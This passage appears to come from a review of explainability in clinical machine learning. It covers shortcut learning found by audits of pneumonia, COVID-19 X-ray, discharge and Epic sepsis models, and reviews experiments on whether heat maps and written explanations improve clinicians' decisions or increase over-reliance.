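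A summary written for a clinician could easily have left out the problem with asthma. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, and they explain its predictions for three patients by listing the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. Asthma would never appear on a list like that, because it lowered the predicted risk of death. A list that included protective terms would have revealed the problem, but only to doctors treating a patient with asthma.

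An expert can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

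### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee first found evidence of a fault in their COVID-19 networks in a test that used no explanations. The networks did well on unused images from the same collection as their training data. Their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. All the positive images in the training data came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a network could score well just by recognising the source. Training on a second dataset, drawn from a single region, did not prevent the drop.

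The drop in accuracy showed that the networks had learned something specific to their training data, but not what it was. Heat maps highlighted the side markers, the corners of the image and the patient's diaphragm. To test whether the networks relied on these features, the researchers swapped the markers and used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that the altered images typically fooled the original networks. This confirms that the networks relied on some of the altered features, but a generative network can change many at once, so the marker swap is more specific evidence.

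A radiologist looking at one patient's heat map might have seen nothing wrong, since some maps highlighted the lungs. Janizek told the Allen School that the models can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. A written summary that mentioned only signs of infection in the lungs would have hidden the shortcuts.

Research teams had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, and the same instructions can produce many different networks. DeGrave and Janizek therefore built and audited hundreds of variants. Their results are good evidence about the general approach, but they can't establish what any particular team's network used. At least one published model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

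### Discharge plans in surgical notes

Hospitals want to predict which patients will go home the next day. Staff notes contain a lot of relevant information, but sometimes they already state when a patient is expected to leave. If a surgeon has written "anticipate discharge tomorrow", a model that repeats this gives the hospital no new information.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, looked for such leaks in BioClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on clinical text. Their data came from 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery at one academic medical centre, of which 438 ended the day after the operation. The audit had four steps:

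1. Train the model to predict next-day discharge, using only notes whose timestamps fell before the discharge decision.
2. Use SHAP to find the words that contributed most to its predictions across the training notes.
3. Mask those words in the training notes if they were also on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
4. Retrain the same model on the masked notes, and test both versions on unaltered notes.

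SHAP consistently ranked "discharge", "dc" and expressions of time among the strongest reasons for predicting discharge, even though the timestamps were in order. Retraining had these effects:

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges that the model found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
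| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a lower score is better. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the original model correctly flagged 68 and wrongly flagged about 43 other patients who did not. The retrained model correctly flagged 57 and wrongly flagged about 29.

These changes are consistent with the original model having relied on discharge terms, but they are weak confirmation. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try masking random words, which might have had a similar effect. They also left the test notes unaltered, so they did not run an ablation test, which would have checked the original model most directly by removing the discharge terms from its input. Their evidence that the retrained model relies less on these terms again comes from SHAP. The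 rule for selecting notes also depended on how long each patient ended up staying, which could itself have leaked the answer to the model.

The audit could mask only words on its prepared list, so it would have left an unexpected giveaway in the notes even if SHAP had ranked it highly. Masking a listed word also does not always remove the information. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the procedure hides only "tomorrow" and leaves "Likely home" visible.

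Whether this note is a leak is also debatable. The surgeon wrote it before the patient left, so a model could legitimately use it, and Cho and colleagues concede that their method can't separate invalid clues from sound clinical planning. The stronger objection to using the note is that the model may be repeating the surgeon's opinion. The hospital might do better without the notes, since a model that used only coded data, such as procedures and demographics, had an AUC of 0.95.

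A doctor would probably not have spotted the fault from an explanation of one prediction. If she read that the model predicted a discharge because the notes mentioned one, she would find this reasonable, and she might have written the note herself. The explanation would be both faithful and plausible. An auditor who sees the same few words ranked highest for hundreds of patients is better placed to ask what the model adds.

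### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known audit of a clinical model, that of Epic Systems' sepsis model, did not use explanations. Epic supplies electronic record software to many US hospitals, and its sepsis model scores patients every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, whose weights an auditor could in principle have read, but the model was proprietary. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that outside researchers raised concerns about its opacity.

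In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with outcomes from 38,455 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Alerts matter most for patients with sepsis whom clinicians have not treated with antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 of these patients.

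Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise.

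The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 patients, which used the timing of the scores to investigate what the model relied on. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model's scores reflected clinicians' suspicions, as shown by the tests and treatments they ordered. Patients also become visibly sicker as sepsis develops, which would make later predictions easier for any model. Still, the model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so the researchers' interpretation is probably at least partly right.

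In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and can be trained on a hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Most alerts were still false alarms at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, where only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

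The evidence is mixed on whether the new version predicts sepsis before clinicians act on a suspicion of it. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently at nine hospitals, so its scores could not influence what clinicians ordered. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall and did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. A measure of precision also rose, which suggests this restriction changed the mix of patients, so the fall may overstate how much the model depends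 on the lactate order.

In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

### What explanations add to measuring outcomes

The Epic audits show how much an auditor can learn from scores, times and diagnoses. Auditors can also directly compare a model's performance between groups of patients. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure. Its AUC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. No explanation could replace this comparison, because a model can use the same inputs for both sexes and still be less accurate for one.

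Researchers can also use logs to find out why a model fails. Noori and colleagues plotted BEACON's predicted risk against the time since the patient's last lactate test. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average prediction fell from 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could mistake this drop for recovery. The model seems to use a recent test as a sign that clinicians are worried. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect, partly because it excluded periods with missing measurements.

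The Bern researchers knew what to plot because people had already anticipated this problem. Explanations help most when nobody suspects a particular cause, as with the corners of the COVID-19 X-rays, because they can narrow thousands of possible causes to a short list for testing.

Explanations can also expose faults that do not show up in outcome data. An auditor who checked the pneumonia model on patients with asthma would have found low predicted risk and few deaths, and would have passed the model. The harm would have appeared only after hospitals began sending such patients home. The discharge model has a milder version of the problem, because the suspect words raised its AUC at the hospital where the researchers tested it. Good results for every subgroup provide little reassurance when the test data share a flaw with the training data.

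A developer can make a post-hoc explanation look harmless, so auditors cannot rely on explanations alone. For example, if a sepsis model uses the hour of the blood test as an input, its auditor should run an ablation test on that input and compare the model's accuracy by day and by night, regardless of the weight SHAP gives the hour.

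## Experiments on clinicians' decisions

Only an experiment with clinicians, not tests on the model, can show whether seeing the table of contributions helps the doctor make a better decision about the woman with suspected sepsis. The experiment has to compare clinicians who see the model's output alone with clinicians who see the same output plus an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and heat maps. The prediction and heat maps together raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, but the heat maps added only 0.8 of those, which could be chance.

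The experiment also has to include wrong advice. If the model is always right, people who follow it blindly score best, and over-reliance looks like a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and it acknowledges this limitation.

### Heat maps of a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Their 2023 study in JAMA involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

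Each clinician judged two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Random assignment determined whether a clinician also saw heat maps. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
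| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The researchers trained a model to predict a patient's age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over appeared to be at high risk. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, that were clearly outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

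With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have improved accuracy a little, had no effect or reduced it slightly. Even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two thirds of the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

The researchers knew that the model predicted age, so they could compare its heat maps with the features it should have been using, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted hospital tag. Highlighting bone is consistent with predicting age, but it is weaker evidence of fidelity than an ablation test would provide, because bones cover much of a chest X-ray and a poor method could highlight them by chance.

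Even if the maps were faithful, their fidelity was not enough. To benefit, a clinician had to look at the map, realise that bone is no reason to diagnose pneumonia, and discount the prediction. Clinicians may not take even the first of these steps. In an eye-tracking experiment in a hospital's simulation suite, 19 intensive care physicians gave more attention to unsafe AI recommendations than to safe ones, but did not give appreciably more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

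The clinicians in Jabbour's study also saw only three biased predictions each. In the audit of the COVID-19 networks, shortcuts became clear only across many X-rays. A clinician who used the biased model for months might therefore notice the pattern, but by then the model would have influenced the care of many patients.

### Written explanations and over-reliance

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heat maps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20, with a different kind of help in each block: the AI's advice alone, with a heat map, with text, and with both.

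The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. They believed each block used a different AI, but the same network made all the predictions. The researchers chose the cases so that the network was right on 70% of them.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help, but this average combined two opposite effects. When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone. When the advice was right but the explanation was relatively poor, participants with text alone were 5.7 points more accurate than those with both, and 6.6 points more accurate than those with a heat map alone. Text alone made participants more inclined to agree with the AI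 in both situations. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other explanation types.

Whether more agreement is good depends on how often the model is right. Suppose text lowers accuracy by 7.3 points on the 30% of cases where the advice is wrong, but has no net effect across all cases. It must then raise accuracy by about 3.1 points on the other 70%. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, text would raise their overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. But they might check a more reliable model less carefully, and so lose more accuracy when it is wrong. Either way, the average result of an experiment like this depends partly on how many errors the researchers include.

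How the network produced its text may help explain why people agreed with it. The network learned to write from sentences in radiologists' reports, and it used its own prediction as an input when writing each explanation. The text therefore supported the prediction in a radiologist's style, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

On average, participants ranked text explanations best of the four options (mean rank 1.85), followed by text combined with heat maps (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps alone (3.11). Slightly more people, however, put the combination first. Participants also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, even though the two were equally accurate. Their preferences were therefore not a reliable way to tell which explanation would protect them from the AI's mistakes.

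Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Better explanation** | Convincing: supports a correct answer | Misleading: supports a mistake |
| **Worse explanation** | Confusing: casts doubt on a correct answer | Revealing: casts doubt on a mistake |

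Explanations were most useful in the convincing and revealing cases, where text and a heat map together were 6.3 points better than no explanation, 4.5 better than a heat map alone and 7.1 better than text alone. In the misleading cases, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they saw text than if they saw no explanation. An accurate description of a shadow on the lung can make a wrong diagnosis of it more persuasive.

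Many of these differences are barely statistically significant, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern among people with no medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, a harmless mole. For each participant, the AI classified ten photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by the language model GPT-4V.

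With the AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The change depended on the kind of help and on whether the AI was right:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are percentage points from the 2025 preprint. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026. The lead author says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that the published results for text were a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong.

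Compared with the bare prediction, text explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Text did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, though the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, text would do worse than the bare prediction once the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time.

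A count of right answers also gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Since about half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about 1 point. The AI mostly helped people recognise harmless moles and did little to help them find cancers.

In this experiment, an image classifier made the prediction, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote a justification for it. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, and the text supported the mistake by pointing out that the mole was asymmetrical. The text sounded authoritative because asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma. It gave a reason a doctor might have for suspecting cancer, but the classifier may have made its prediction for a different reason.

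Three dermatologists rated the explanations for clinical correctness and informativeness, but their agreement was only fair to moderate. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people did 11.7 points better with text than with heat maps. They seem to have accepted the text without being able to judge its quality.

### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who averaged six years of experience. Their task was much harder. They saw photographs of 34 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. On their own, they put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. The AI, which was right about 79% of the time, raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

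When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. But their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points. The result therefore does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians are resilient to bad advice, or the claim in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors. If 88 of 100 physicians misdiagnose a photograph and all 88 then adopt a different wrong diagnosis from the AI, they have relied on bad advice, but accuracy stays at 12%. A better measure would be how many physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

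The researchers also measured deference, counting participants as deferential if they gave no correct answer on any image that the AI got wrong. Participants who ignore the AI can also meet this definition if they lack skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and two of the images come with wrong advice. If the physician has an 11.5% chance of being right about each image, they will get both wrong, and so count as deferential, 78% of the time. A lay person who also ignores the AI but has a 69.7% chance on each image would count as deferential only 9% of the time.

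The same problem affects two other results. Deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI, but less accurate people are more likely to count as deferential. Xu and colleagues take this result as a sign that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of them were deferential. The students may have trusted the AI more, or they may have known less about skin disease.

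The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were trained professionals, but the biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. They started at 73.0%, so their accuracy had much more room to fall. Experienced physicians may still be better at rejecting bad advice, since they can check an explanation against what they already know.

Text was the least helpful format for the physicians. It raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. The 8.1-point difference is uncertain (confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4), so it is weak evidence for giving physicians the prediction without an explanation. However, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with text, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without the AI. This could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask for a second opinion.

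### Seeing the AI's answer first

If the doctor treating the woman with suspected sepsis sees the model's 60% before thinking about the case, the figure may influence how the doctor interprets everything else. Xu and colleagues tested for this effect in both of their experiments. Some participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their diagnosis. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the answer hidden.

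Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The estimated difference was 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians, and both confidence intervals included zero. But the researchers report that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. It also raised the share of deferential participants in most groups. The average increase among lay people was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, in the group that saw text.

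This comparison is fairer than the one between physicians and lay people. Participants were randomly assigned to an order, so differences in skill should not distort the result. But it rests on very few physicians. Dividing 153 physicians among four kinds of help and two orders leaves about 19 in each group, and 19% of 19 is about four people.

Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them clear evidence for letting clinicians decide first. The practice is still a sensible precaution, because a doctor who has already written down her own diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, and it is easy to do when there is time. Zewe reports a similar suggestion, that software should require a diagnosis from the user and then offer other conditions to consider.

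Having doctors record their opinion before they see the model's output would be harder with a sepsis alert, because one purpose of the alert is to bring them to patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. At most, the software could flag the patient for review and withhold the percentage and explanation until the doctor has made her own assessment.

### Explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning

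Physicians might benefit more from explanations that use their own concepts. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system around a list of features that dermatologists look for, such as black dots near the edge of a mole. A neural network predicts which features are present, and the system diagnoses melanoma if at least two of them are signs of melanoma. The clinician sees a list of the predicted features, with the corresponding regions outlined on the image.

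The list has perfect fidelity for the last step, because the program calculates the diagnosis from it. How the network detects each feature remains opaque, so Chanda and colleagues also ran a form of deletion test. They replaced the pixels in the most highlighted regions with random values and measured how much the network's output changed. This method has the usual problem with replacement pixels, but it tests fidelity directly, which is unusual in an experiment with clinicians.

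The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images in three phases. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles:

| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% |
| AI diagnosis | 72.3% |
| AI diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

Adding the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's by about 18%. The clinicians also agreed with the AI more often, and their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The confidence interval for that last change runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the increase is real, an explanation with good evidence of fidelity increased over-reliance.

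A later experiment found that explanations slightly improved accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. The gain is statistically significant, but over 16 images it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

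The design makes it hard to tell what caused the gain. Every dermatologist saw the explanations in the second round, at least two weeks after diagnosing the same images without them. The researchers cite radiology research to argue that doctors rarely remember medical images. But people can get better at a task, or take more care over it, without remembering particular images. A comparison group that saw the AI's diagnoses without explanations in both rounds would have shown the size of this effect.

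The researchers had also changed the classifier, giving it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that they could train it on more images. The new classifier was more accurate, but its diagnosis no longer followed from the listed features. It could display features that had not contributed to a melanoma diagnosis, and the main text of the paper reports no test of whether this happened.

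The gain in accuracy was therefore significant in the experiment with the weaker guarantee of fidelity. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant. In 2024, clinicians saw every feature the network had detected, including those detected with low confidence, and also had to rate their own confidence and trust. In 2025, they saw only the feature detected with the highest confidence and just had to make a diagnosis. The shorter explanation may have been easier to use.

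Explanations can also save time. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* tested a readable network with six ophthalmologists screening photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Showing them explanations along with the prediction added little to their overall accuracy but made their decisions faster. In Kayser's experiment, explanations slowed participants down, from 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the advice alone to 43.1 seconds with text and a heat map. An explanation that speeds up one task may slow down another, so developers would have to measure the effect on speed for each use.

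### Differences between clinicians

An average can also hide large differences between individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in the UK estimate how many days old a pregnancy was from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. These clinicians normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging by eye was unfamiliar.

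The model estimated a fetus's age by comparing parts of the image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanation for an estimate of about 30 weeks, for example, was in effect that the fetus resembled others of that age. The clinicians assessed 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted its estimates unchanged.

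Six of the ten clinicians had smaller errors with explanations than with the estimate alone, and four had larger ones. The largest improvement was 7.1 days, for a clinician who agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. The largest deterioration was 4.6 days. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69% and their error grew by 4.4 days. They later wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's opinion.

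Clinicians' age, experience or earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved, but a hospital would learn this only after giving them the explanations. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real predictor. Some of the variation may also be chance, since nobody repeated the second stage to see how much a clinician's error changes without new information.

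Nicolson and colleagues also measured over-reliance, which they defined as moving towards the model's estimate when it was less accurate than the clinician's first estimate. This definition is convenient because estimates of gestational age aren't just right or wrong, but it can count a good decision as a mistake. For example, a clinician might first estimate 190 days and the model 212 when the pregnancy is 200 days old. If she then revises her estimate to 200, she is exactly right, but the measure counts this as over-reliance because the model's error of 12 days was larger than her initial error of 10. Combining two imperfect estimates is often a good strategy, so studies of models that predict a number should also report whether the final estimate improved.

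The screen showed only four of the model's comparisons, which accounted for 80% of its calculation on average. This figure is useful because it shows how much the explanation leaves out, but it doesn't establish that the network had responded to the highlighted parts of the images. One clinician found that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the image being examined. The explanation may have been faulty, or the network may have been comparing features that a sonographer would not recognise.

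### What the experiments leave open about fidelity

Most of these experiments did not test fidelity directly:

| Experiment | What the researchers checked about the explanations | Effect of adding them to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, biased model | Heat maps matched the known bias | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Chest X-rays | Clinical correctness | No significant overall difference |
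| Skin photographs, lay people with text | Clinical correctness and informativeness | +2.9 points, not significant |
| Skin photographs, physicians with text | Clinical correctness and informativeness | −8.1 points, not significant |
| Melanoma, 2024 | Effect of scrambling the highlighted pixels | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Melanoma, 2025 | No fidelity test in the main text | +2.8 points, significant |
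| Age of a pregnancy | Share of the model's reasoning on screen | Average error 1.4 days smaller, not significant |

Clinical correctness is a poor substitute for fidelity, and Kayser and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two. For example, a heat map that correctly showed a network relying on a side marker would get a low rating for clinical correctness.

In Kayser's experiment, explanations with low ratings helped people reject wrong advice. Faithful explanations of bad reasoning might help in the same way, but the experiment provides no way to distinguish them from explanations that misreported the model. It also doesn't show whether a highly rated explanation of a wrong prediction described the model accurately or was plausible but inaccurate.

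To test whether fidelity itself helps, researchers would have to vary it and keep everything else the same. Two groups of doctors could see the same patients, the same 60% output and tables of the same length. One table would list the inputs that drove the output, and the other would list equally plausible inputs that had little effect. Some of the patients should have a complication that is missing from the model's inputs, such as the seizure that raised the woman's lactate. A doctor with the faithful table could then correct the output properly, while a doctor with the other table would correct for something the model had hardly used. If the two groups made equally good decisions, fidelity would have no measurable value to the doctor in that task, though an auditor might still need it.

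*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes close to this design. For ten cases, its researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs to create false explanations of a recommended insulin dose, and did not tell the clinicians. However, experts first checked that none of the false explanations resembled a plausible but rare clinical situation, so a clinician could reject them as implausible without knowing anything about the model. False but plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider the most dangerous, would be a harder test.

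All the experiments described in detail here used stored cases or simulations, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Other studies have tested decision support in live care, including one of 6,848 pneumonia patients, covered in the systematic review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, that reported 38% lower mortality within 30 days. Such a result reflects the whole system, including its predictions and its place in the hospital's routine, so it does not show what any explanation contributed. Few trials, if any, have randomised the explanation itself in live care.

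Such a trial could produce quite different results. Participants in these experiments saw between six and a few dozen cases with each kind of explanation, and were asked to pay attention. A doctor who uses the same model for a year might learn which explanations tend to accompany its mistakes, or might stop reading the explanations after the first week.

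## What clinicians say they want and how they rate explanations

An experiment can measure whether an explanation improves a decision, but it shows little about why clinicians use some explanations and ignore others. To find out, researchers watch clinicians at work, interview them and ask them to rate explanations. The results are useful for design, but high ratings are weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful or useful than they might seem.

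### A prediction graph for cerebral palsy

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian development team for 18 months. The team's model uses a three-minute video of a baby to predict, as a percentage, the risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage. Specialists make the same assessment by eye, and one described it as a "gut feeling". Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants, and a researcher spent 73 hours observing in the clinic.

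The developers expected to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. They asked the clinicians what explanations they would want, but the clinicians couldn't say. They then showed the clinicians predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model's prediction of 1% matched the clinicians' own view, and they shrugged. The model also predicted 1% for the second infant, but the clinicians were slightly worried about this child, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

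The developers found a suitable format for explanations by watching the clinicians disagree about a video. One clinician had noticed signs of cerebral palsy and her two colleagues had not. She replayed a ten-second clip, pointing at the screen, until they saw the signs too. The developers then graphed the model's predicted risk for each five-second window, so that the clinicians could replay the high-risk parts in the same way.

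The model put the third infant's overall risk at 8%, but the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that without other signs this is usually a coincidence. The only serious disagreement was over the eighth infant, whom the model put at 76% and the clinicians considered low-risk. One clinician first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the baby's movements, on which the baby "did not do very well". The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

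The graph accurately shows when the model's predicted risk was high, but not which movement raised it. The clinicians inferred that it was the clenched fist, and the paper describes no test of whether the model had responded to the fist. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such a display can create an illusion of understanding. Clinicians who believe that the model reasons as they do may not check its predictions carefully enough, and may assume they are wrong when its prediction differs from theirs.

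The study is good evidence that the graph fitted how the clinicians worked, but not that it improved their decisions. The team revealed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and the paper doesn't report whether the eighth infant turned out to have cerebral palsy. Two of its authors were also informants in the study, and the university and hospital may profit from the system.

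In the failed interviews, specialists with years of experience could not describe the explanation they later used for one infant after another. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask clinicians to imagine using a tool.

### When two methods explain one alert differently

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three main factors behind the alert according to two explanation methods.

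For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the second method's list omitted it. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Such disagreements are normal because attribution methods measure different things about a model.

The participants were mostly untroubled by inaccurate explanations. Six said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said they would probably always take an alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, because staff have to find out what is wrong with the patient anyway. Three participants pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision.

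This is a reasonable attitude to an alert whose main effect is to bring someone to the bedside. However, the researchers chose only patients for whom the alert was correct. In practice, a nurse doesn't know whether an alert is correct when it appears, and two conflicting explanations might be one of the few visible signs of a problem. The study therefore can't show whether clinicians would notice that sign or dismiss it.

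Participants preferred some explanations to others, largely because they found them more plausible. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust to how well the tool matched their own thinking. The researchers judged the explanations' correctness similarly, by whether they named the vital sign that triggered the alarm. But that vital sign shows what later happened to the patient, not what the model used. If the model had relied on how long the patient had been in hospital, a faithful explanation would have been judged wrong.

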